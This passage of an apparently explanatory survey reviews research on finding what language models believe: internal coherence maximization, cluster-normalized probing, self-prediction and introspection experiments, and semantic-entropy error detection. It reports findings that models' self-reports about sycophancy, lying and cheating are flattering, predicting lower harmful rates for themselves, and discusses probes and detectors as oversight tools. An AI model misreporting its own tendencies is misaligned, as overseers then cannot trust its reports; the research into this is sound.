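### Internal coherence maximization

Wen and colleagues added a requirement that goes beyond logic, that the model should be able to predict each answer from the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of true/false labels with the highest score:

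score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions).

The program computes the log-probability that the model assigns to a label, given the other examples and their labels. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
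3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. If exactly one of each pair is true, four labellings remain. In one of these, honesty is more harmless than lying but hacking tests is more harmless than writing correct code. A model with an ordinary idea of harmlessness would instead predict that statements 2 and 4 are true together and the other two are false, so that labelling scores highest.

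With thousands of examples, a computer can't try every labelling, so the program builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and fixes any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favouring those that have a logical connection to examples it has already labelled.
3. It gives that example the label the model finds most likely in view of the others.
4. If this creates a contradiction, it tries every consistent way to label the two examples involved and keeps the one that scores best.
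5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

The last step stops the search from getting stuck early. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the starting temperature of 10, but less than a 1% chance once the temperature falls to 1. The program can also return to an example and change its label. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

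Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

| Task | Existing labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Internal coherence maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
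| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The existing labels were correct answers, except on the third task, where they came from individual human raters. On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the method recovered an ability that those annotators could not have taught. The team also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with those labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

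Logical consistency played a smaller part in this than the name suggests. Removing the logical rules made the results only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions. The rules were essential for the choice between replies, but mainly because without them the program almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels very easy to predict from one another. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability was the main reason for the method's success.

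Another of their experiments is more relevant to belief. They added random errors to the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the method's labels. When they put each set in the prompt as examples, the method's labels always worked better. They suspect that the method's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task.

Answers can be mutually predictable even when the model is simulating someone else's beliefs. The opinions of a typical conspiracy theorist, for example, are easy to predict from one another. The result on misconceptions is some evidence that this problem did not arise here, because those questions have popular wrong answers and a method that picked the popular answers would not have reached 90.9%. But the prompt was about which claims were true, and the questions were well known and had settled answers. The method might pick out a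 different point of view when the question is political or nobody knows the answer.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method was bound to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, always counted that poem as the better one, and asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. This shows a limit on using the method to teach a model what its users want, since nobody had told the model to prefer poems that mention the sun. It doesn't count against the method as a way to find beliefs, because the model presumably didn't have that preference.

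### Removing distractions before the search

Another approach keeps the same rules but first removes irrelevant features from the activations. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. The average keeps what the halves share, such as the word "Banana", and largely cancels what differs between them, including which half is true. They then use a clustering program to group the pairs by these averages. Within each group, they subtract the average activation of the "positive" texts from the activation of each "positive" text, do the same for the "negative" texts, and rescale the activations.

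The grouping matters because the distraction was a combination of the extra word and the label. Suppose one activation records this combination as 3 or −3.

| End of the text | Activation | After subtracting averages over all pairs | After subtracting averages within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "negative. Banana" | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | −3 | −3 | 0 |
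| "negative. Shed" | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The "positive" texts average 0 across all the pairs, so the usual subtraction changes nothing. They average 3 among the "Banana" pairs, and subtracting 3 from those texts removes the distraction. The difference between true and false remains as long as each group contains both good and bad reviews.

The method raised the accuracy of CCS on the language model Mistral-7B from 53 to 77% with the random words, and from 56 to 77% when the prompt included the opinion of Alice, the fictional reviewer. For principal component analysis (PCA), accuracy rose from 51 to 81% with the random words but only from 68 to 69% with Alice's opinion. The distractions were also weaker than the original experiments suggested. On three models, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result in which Alice's dislike of capitalism misled CCS.

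Laurito and colleagues' method made no difference when they varied the instructions. Whether or not they used the grouping, CCS was about 66% accurate with a plain question and 76% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful professor. They acknowledge that they have not solved how to separate a model's knowledge from that of someone it simulates. A professor's answers concern the same questions as the model's beliefs and often agree with them, so they can't be subtracted as a distraction.

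### Tests in harder conditions

Most of these methods had done well on datasets with balanced answers, clear questions and no strong distractions. Canavan and colleagues removed each of these advantages in turn. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and had them answer without written reasoning.

They compared CCS and PCA with simple prompting and with bootstrapping, which is related to internal coherence maximization but takes less compute. Bootstrapping puts the model's own labels into the next prompt as examples and repeats this several times. They also tested a probe trained with labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder tasks.

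In the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The prompt also said that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Mentioning the professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalization, which Canavan and colleagues tried with CCS and PCA, did not noticeably reduce the effect of the professor's answer.

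They attribute the difference to salience, which is plausible, but the professor's opinion is also evidence about the answer. Someone unsure of the answer would reasonably lean toward the professor's opinion. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect a change in what the model believed, rather than a probe that had stopped tracking belief.

The test on political statements doesn't have this problem. The team chose statements from a fact-checking website so that accuracy and political leaning were unrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly sorted the statements by leaning, as it should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still matched leaning more closely than correctness. A small model may not have learned whether an obscure claim about a state budget is true, but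 it can often detect the claim's politics from the wording.

Results with unbalanced data were more mixed. When every maths solution in the training data was wrong, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with balanced data. This was surprising, because subtracting the averages should then have removed the difference between true and false. When every solution was correct, both methods did much worse, as expected.

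The team also tried sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method ranked a random malicious sequence above a random safe one more than 75% of the time. The probe trained on comparing numbers, which was not trained on these examples, did so 87% of the time on the larger model but only 67% on the smaller one.

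The last test mixed maths solutions with claims about values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Canavan and colleagues wanted extreme scores for the maths and middling scores for the values. They measured

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of all the scores,

where the two kinds of claim count equally in the total. If all the value claims got the same score, equal to the average for the maths, the result would be 100%. If both kinds of claim had the same spread of scores and the same average, it would be 50%. Every method that lacked labels for these tasks stayed below 60%, even though some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time.

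This is a serious fault for someone who wants to know which answers to trust, but it is weaker evidence about belief. People can be as sure that cruelty is wrong as they are of a sum, and a model might also have firm views about values. CCS also partly separated the claims by the dataset they came from. That failure is more telling, because a claim's source is neither a factual nor a moral opinion.

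The team tried remedies similar to Burns's plan to list candidates and choose among them. They combined up to 256 random probes or PCA directions, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy task. Some ensembles did better, notably on the political statements, but none was reliable across all the tests. Weighting by agreement works poorly when most of the probes track the same distracting feature.

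Canavan and colleagues did not test consistency rules stricter than those used in CCS and bootstrapping, so their results don't show that such rules would fail.

### Choosing among coherent candidates

Additional consistency rules help rule out features unrelated to anyone's opinions, such as letter counts and random words. They barely help choose between two coherent sets of opinions, such as the model's beliefs and its picture of public opinion, because both would pass.

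To tell two such candidates apart, we need a question on which they differ, such as a popular myth with a known answer. Labels on easy questions can also help, which may be why the probe trained on comparing numbers did so well on malicious commands. Both methods give up some of the independence from answer keys that made consistency checks attractive.

Stricter consistency requirements also select for accuracy, which isn't the same as belief. Suppose a model has a mistaken view about a drug's side effects but can predict what a good pharmacist would say about them. A researcher who kept the candidate with the most correct answers would choose the model's prediction of the pharmacist's answers over the model's own view.

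## Can a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

Consistency rules barely help to distinguish a model's own beliefs from its representation of someone else's, since both can be coherent. Self-prediction tests look for information about the model that only the model might have. A researcher asks the model to forecast a property of its own answer to a prompt, runs the prompt separately, and checks whether the forecast was right. If the model forecasts better than any well-informed outsider, it may have such information, and its reports about its own beliefs might then be more than good guesses.

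### Why an accurate forecast is not enough

Self-prediction is a consistency check that compares what a model says it would do with what it does. Suppose a model predicts that its answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" would begin with "S", and in a separate run it answers "Sydney". The model passes the check, although its answer is false. It may not believe the answer either, because a model can correctly predict that it will repeat a common mistake.

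A correct forecast also doesn't show where the model got its information. Binder, Chua and colleagues point out in *Looking Inward* (2024) that GPT-4o can truthfully say it is GPT-4o, but probably learned this from its training data or its prompt. Researchers therefore look for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and behavioural data lacks. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues use hunger as the human example in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others must rely on outward signs.

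Binder and colleagues test this by comparing two models. They count a model as knowing a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. They could not supply all of that data, so they gave the stronger model many examples of the first model's behaviour instead.

### Forecasting short answers

The questions in the experiment began with "Suppose you were asked the following", then gave a prompt and asked about the answer.

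| Prompt inside the question | What the model forecasts about its answer |
|---|---|
| Continue the sentence "Early in 1931, the" | Its second character |
| Give the next number after 1, 4, 6 | Whether it is even or odd |
| Answer a multiple-choice question about photosynthesis | Whether it is B or D |
| Say whether a business should raise its prices | Whether it is the more wealth-seeking choice |

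Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their answer, rather than the whole answer, because a model could produce the whole answer by ignoring the surrounding question and just responding to the prompt. They also made the models reply without written reasoning, so a model could not write out its answer and then inspect it.

Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. That strategy can score highly. For example, if a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time.

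The team then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour from six sets of tasks and tested it on six others. GPT-4o's average accuracy on the new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. These averages combine yes-or-no questions with questions that have many possible answers, so 50% is not chance level. After training, GPT-4o still did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting some properties, such as the third word of its output.

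### Predicting another model

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access using cross-prediction, in which they trained GPT-4o to predict the behaviour of Meta's Llama 70B, and Llama to predict GPT-4o's. In each comparison, both models learned from the same number and mix of examples.

| Whose behaviour | Llama's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

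Llama predicted itself 16.7 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it, and GPT-4o predicted itself 12.8 points better than Llama predicted it. If one model were just better at the task, it should have predicted both models better. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than another model predicted it, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly improved after 10,000 training examples and levelled off at 35.2%. The advantage also remained on prompts where behaviour was about equally varied before and after training, so it did not arise merely because training had made each model's behaviour easier to predict.

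The wording of the cross-prediction questions may have been a handicap, because they still asked what "you" would answer when the correct answers were another model's. Binder and colleagues expected tens of thousands of examples to overcome this, and early experiments supported this expectation.

The models' forecasts also reflected how likely their different answers were. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should forecast "a" as the second letter with 70% probability and "e" with 30%. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, not these probabilities. Yet on one task with animals, self-prediction training cut the average error in Llama's forecast probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller for other properties.

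### Forecasts after a change in behaviour

A model might have memorised facts about its own behaviour during training. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour. The new training contained no hypothetical questions, so the model was not given the correct forecasts for its new behaviour. For example, if it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" and now continued it with "China", the correct forecast for the second letter would change from "o" to "h".

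On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the forecasts did not come only from memorised facts about the old model, although they were still wrong about the new behaviour nearly two times in three.

### Where the advantage disappears

The models failed to predict properties of their own long answers. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. Training on self-prediction also brought no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on tests of whether a model could coordinate with copies of itself.

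The most informative failure was in predicting sycophancy, which here means the tendency to abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted its own sycophancy with 74.5% accuracy, well above the 50% from always giving the most common answer, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's sycophancy with 76.5% accuracy. Llama did far better here than in the main experiment, where its accuracy averaged 48.5%, but this is not evidence of privileged access because GPT-4o did at least as well.

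### Simulating the answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by simulating themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" may first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the "u". This would explain why the forecasts followed the changed behaviour, and why they failed on long answers, which a model probably cannot work out before it starts to reply.

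A sceptic can describe the same process without mentioning introspection. Perhaps training taught the model to ignore "Suppose you were asked" and answer an ordinary two-step question by working out the next word and then giving its second letter, much as a model can name the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands without first writing "France". Llama would then predict Llama better than GPT-4o does, because Llama's own answer counts as the correct one.

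The task requires more than repeating an answer, and models failed at it before training. But the sceptic can still say that training taught the models to take the extra step. Self-simulation and answering the embedded question may be the same computation, in which case the dispute is about whether to call that computation introspection.

A system can predict its own behaviour better than another system can without containing any description of itself or its faults. Suppose a faulty calculator computes 17 × 24 as 409 instead of 408. If it has a button that shows whether the result is odd or even, it will correctly "forecast" that its own answer is odd. A working calculator with the same button would show "even", which is the wrong prediction for the faulty one.

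If a model predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself, a correct prediction is much the same kind of evidence of belief as a matching answer to a reworded question. Both show that the model reaches the same answer by a slightly different route.

### The advantage of being similar

A model can also predict itself better than another model does simply because no other model is as similar to it. For example, a model trained on British text would say it writes "colour" because it learned that spelling, and it would write "colour" for the same reason. A model trained on American text would say and write "color". Each predicts itself better than the other does, but a third model trained on the same British text would predict the British model just as well.

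*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this similarity in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some of the models were nearly identical, such as versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting points.

Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities it gave the two sentences, and also asked it questions such as which was the better English sentence. On both measures, the models usually preferred the grammatical sentence, but the two measures often differed on which pairs a model got right. Agreement between the measures was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

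The team then compared the stated preferences of every model A with the probabilities of every model B, including cases where A and B were the same model. They used 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. In simplified form, their test was

match(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B),

where "same" is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Similarity was how closely the two models' probabilities agreed. If models had privileged access, c would be positive, because a model's statements would match its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts.

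Similar models predicted each other better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. Its statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a copy trained from a different random start. Once the team accounted for similarity, a model's statements matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

In a second experiment, the models chose between two possible next words in passages from Wikipedia and recent news, in grammatical nonsense, and in random strings of words. Any privileged access would be easier to detect in the nonsense and random strings, because they had no correct continuation that could make all the models agree. The result was the same as in the first experiment.

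These findings conflict less with those of Binder and colleagues than they may seem to, because Song's team tested models without self-prediction training, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before such training. But the criticism still applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which differ in many ways. A fairer comparison would use a close relative of Llama, trained on Llama's behaviour. If the relative predicted Llama's behaviour nearly as well as Llama did, most of Llama's advantage would come from similarity, just as another calculator with the same fault would also give 409.

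### Reports about sampling temperature

The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. They counted this as introspection because the temperature helped cause the judgement.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this standard is too easy to meet. If someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, the person can correctly say that they have a fever. The fever caused the reading, which caused the report, but a nurse could have learned the same thing from the thermometer.

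Song's team varied both the temperature and the instructions, asking four OpenAI and Google models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Overall, they judged their own temperature no better than chance, and other models that saw only the instruction and the sentence did just as well.

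This convincingly shows that the models' reports were based on the style of the text. It is weaker evidence about reports on other matters, because a model is unlikely to represent a setting that software applies after the model has calculated its probabilities.

The same team proposed a stricter definition of introspection. The model must learn about its internal state by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Self-simulation may not meet this standard, because someone with access to Llama could run it on the prompt and read off the second letter, with about the same amount of computation and nearly perfect accuracy. Binder and colleagues allowed the third party to learn from examples of Llama's behaviour but not to run Llama, so whether Llama has privileged access depends partly on what the third party is allowed to do.

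### Reports about activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models can report on their own activations. They built a probe that read a property such as moral acceptability from a model's activations, and used the readings to sort sentences into two groups. They then showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

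Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model may be able to infer the labels from the text. If one group contains kind acts and the other cruel ones, a model can label a new sentence by judging the act it describes, without monitoring its own activations. So they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, but that direction no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell to nearly what it would get by always giving the more common label.

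Ji-An's team had also used labels based on the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the input embeddings alone, which are the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before its layers do any processing. The classifiers did as well as the model or better.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment on conflicting beliefs by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. For example, a model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris but read a text that says it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team used the model's activations to calculate how strongly it represented each answer, and sorted the results into three levels. After seeing 30 examples, the model had to predict the levels for new cases. Singh and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of classifiers given the embeddings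 of only two names.

| Strength to predict | The model itself | Classifier given "France" and "Rome" | Classifier given "Paris" and "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned answer, Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| Answer in the text, Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Learned answer, Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% | 55% |
| Answer in the text, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% | 48% |

The classifiers did better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the three levels, even though they saw neither the misleading text nor any sign of a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on simple properties such as how common a name is, because models tend to recall facts about well-known things more reliably.

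A model could therefore seem to report how strongly it holds a belief when it is really judging how familiar the names are. The classifiers had an advantage because they could learn from many more than 30 examples, and their success does not prove that the models used the same cues. But it does show that the original results do not require privileged access. The shuffled labels also leave open the possibility that a model can monitor meaningful features of its activations but not arbitrary directions. The meaningful features are the ones that the text tends to reveal.

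Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own states as states. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold. Its report would depend on its internal state and might be very accurate, but the program wouldn't have to represent that state as its own. Singh and colleagues say the same of self-simulation, because a model can extract a letter from "Fuji" without representing that "Fuji" is its answer.

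Similar doubts apply to concept-injection experiments, another line of work on introspection. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple probe could easily locate the alteration that a model had to report in these experiments.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control their activations when the text gave them no clues. They told four Llama and Qwen models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score. The score came from a probe that used the model's activations to estimate, for example, how positive the sentence was, but the models were not told this. In one sentiment example, the readings became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positive readings, rewarded negative ones or was random. The feedback had a small effect for some models and datasets, but the effect was not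 consistent. A model might still be able to report a state it cannot control, just as people can feel their hearts race without being able to slow them.

### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, report a positive result with better protection against guessing. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. For instance, the model might have to imagine that it is Macbeth choosing between two flats that differ in size, ceiling height and three other respects. The team gave each of the five attributes a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The better option was the one with the higher total,

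score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights.

The team used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

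| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the results in the second row, because the original models could not guess the weights. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because the choices and reports came from separate conversations. For the last row, the team trained each model on the correct weights of half the characters and tested it on the other half.

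The extra training also improved reports about preferences the team had not taught. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This improvement is harder to interpret because these weights were not random. If a model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean reflects common sense about what he would like, another model might guess the weights too.

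Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the model a description of Macbeth, such as "prefers low ceilings", which it could repeat without examining how it decides. Singh and colleagues call Plunkett's finding the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but also leave open whether the model monitors its decisions or retrieves stored self-knowledge.

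Either way, the reports matched what the model did in separate conversations, so they contained information about its behaviour. But they described the preferences the model used when playing Macbeth, and a model may be able to describe a character accurately without sharing the character's views. An outsider allowed to question the model could also have recovered the weights from its choices, as the researchers did.

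### General tendencies

Users are more likely to ask what a model tends to do than which letter its answer would begin with. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models on such questions, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without extended reasoning. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects, then asked it to predict those rates.

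The next table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The last column has an advantage because it averages several answers, which removes some of their random error. A fairer comparison is to test one model's answers against its own behaviour and that of other models. The answers correlated only slightly more with the model's own behaviour (0.27) than with the behaviour of others (0.25).

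On several of the evaluations, the models differed enough that each had plenty to predict about its own behaviour. There was less to predict on academic subjects, because the models largely agreed on which ones were hard. But when they acted as customer-service agents, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly. Larger models were better at predicting AI behaviour in some cases, but the improvement wasn't specific to their own behaviour.

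Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. When a high rate of a behaviour would be harmful, models that saw only a description predicted a rate about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not lie is therefore weak evidence about what that model would do, and is probably too favourable.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest why these results differ from those of Binder and colleagues. A model can work out its answer to one short prompt while making the forecast, but not the share of a thousand conversations in which it would give in to pressure. To forecast that share, it needs some stored description of its tendencies, and its training data contains many descriptions of AI assistants but few of that particular model.

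### Explaining what changes an answer

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied forecasts about the causes of particular mistakes. In one case, parameter names apparently misled Google's Gemma 3. When asked to explain a function with parameters named "max" and "min", it gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

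The team trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour, and the models' predictions improved even on new kinds of prompts. Karvonen and colleagues call this self-explanation, without implying that the models introspect. Better predictions alone do not show that a model has privileged access to itself, because another model might learn to make them too, as GPT-4o did with Llama's sycophancy.

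*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports more favourable evidence from models trained to explain their behaviour using a fixed set of target explanations. The models' behaviour changed during training, and their explanations came to fit the new behaviour better than the targets did. Like the changed version of GPT-4o, these models tracked a change that nobody had described to them. By contrast, when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own tendencies, the training changed the models' behaviour, but their descriptions still partly matched how they used to behave. The difference may again be that a model can work out a particular response while explaining it, but not a general tendency.

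### Where reports get their information

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026) follows how models learn preferences and finds that accurate reports appear suddenly, long after the models have learned to make the right decisions. This is evidence against the idea that a model learns to describe its choices as soon as it learns to make them. The reports could still come from stored self-knowledge rather than depend on the states they describe, since a model could also acquire that knowledge late in training.

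*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that a model can report an internal state accurately without relying on that state. Ordinary training taught models to report an internal signal by using other information that usually accompanied it. When the researchers altered the signal itself during training, the models learned to rely on the signal. Changing a state while leaving the accompanying information alone is a more direct test than measuring accuracy, because it shows which of the two the report depends on.

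The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access before such training, but proposes training a different model to predict the same reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The clearest advantages are for short answers that a model can work out on the spot, and even for these, nobody has yet compared a model trained to predict itself with a closely related model trained on the same behaviour.

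## When do models agree with themselves and still get the answer wrong?

A model can correctly predict that it will give a false answer, and give that same answer every time someone asks. This limits a common way of catching errors, in which a program asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. The method works because a model that has not learned the answer often gives a different one each time, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently.

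### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

If a model gives a particular answer to a prompt with probability p, ten samples will all give that answer with probability p¹⁰. That is about 0.6% when p is 0.6 and about 90% when p is 0.99. Ten matching samples are therefore good evidence that the model strongly favours the answer, but the calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

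A program that compares answers word for word will treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead measured how much a model's answers vary in meaning. (Farquhar also led the critique of contrast-consistent search.) Their program works in three steps:

1. It samples ten answers to a question.
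2. It groups them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges whether they do.
3. It calculates the semantic entropy of the groups.

The formula is

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups c of P(c) × ln P(c)),

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

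One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes named the right protein variant, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If six of ten answers were G12C and four were G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.67, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten meant different things.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, a random wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a random right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 69% for an entropy score that ignored meaning and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. The program that grouped answers by meaning sometimes made mistakes, such as counting "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched.

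Farquhar and colleagues designed the score for what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it does not cover mistakes a model has learned from its training data, lies told for a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. The score did well in their tests partly because the models, such as Llama 2, made many errors that varied, which larger models make less often.

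### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that this method misses. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any differed. The test is strict but not perfect, since a model that gave the wrong answer only 95% of the time would still repeat it in all 15 samples nearly half the time.

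In nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. The models answered science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Larger models were therefore wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

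Tan and colleagues then tested four families of error detector on four models. For each model, they built two test sets with the same correct answers and equal numbers of wrong ones. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. The table shows how often a detector rated a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one, averaged over the models and both question sources.

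| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 75% | 56% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 79% | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Probe trained on the other source of questions | 89% | 75% |
| The same probe plus a probe on a second model | 92% | 83% |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors don't vary, so their entropy is close to 0, while some correct answers do vary. A score based on variation will therefore tend to rate the errors as safer than the correct answers. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the definition doesn't imply that they would get worse.

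For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's activations predicted whether the answer was correct. This helped because the two models often made different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error in every sample on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Some of the improvement may come from consulting a model that has learned more. On answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a probe on that model's activations scored 82.5% at detecting self-consistent science errors. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 84.5%, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 87.9%. A probe on the 70-billion model alone scored 87.4%, so the Qwen model's activations added only 0.5 percentage points.

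### Agents that keep taking the same route

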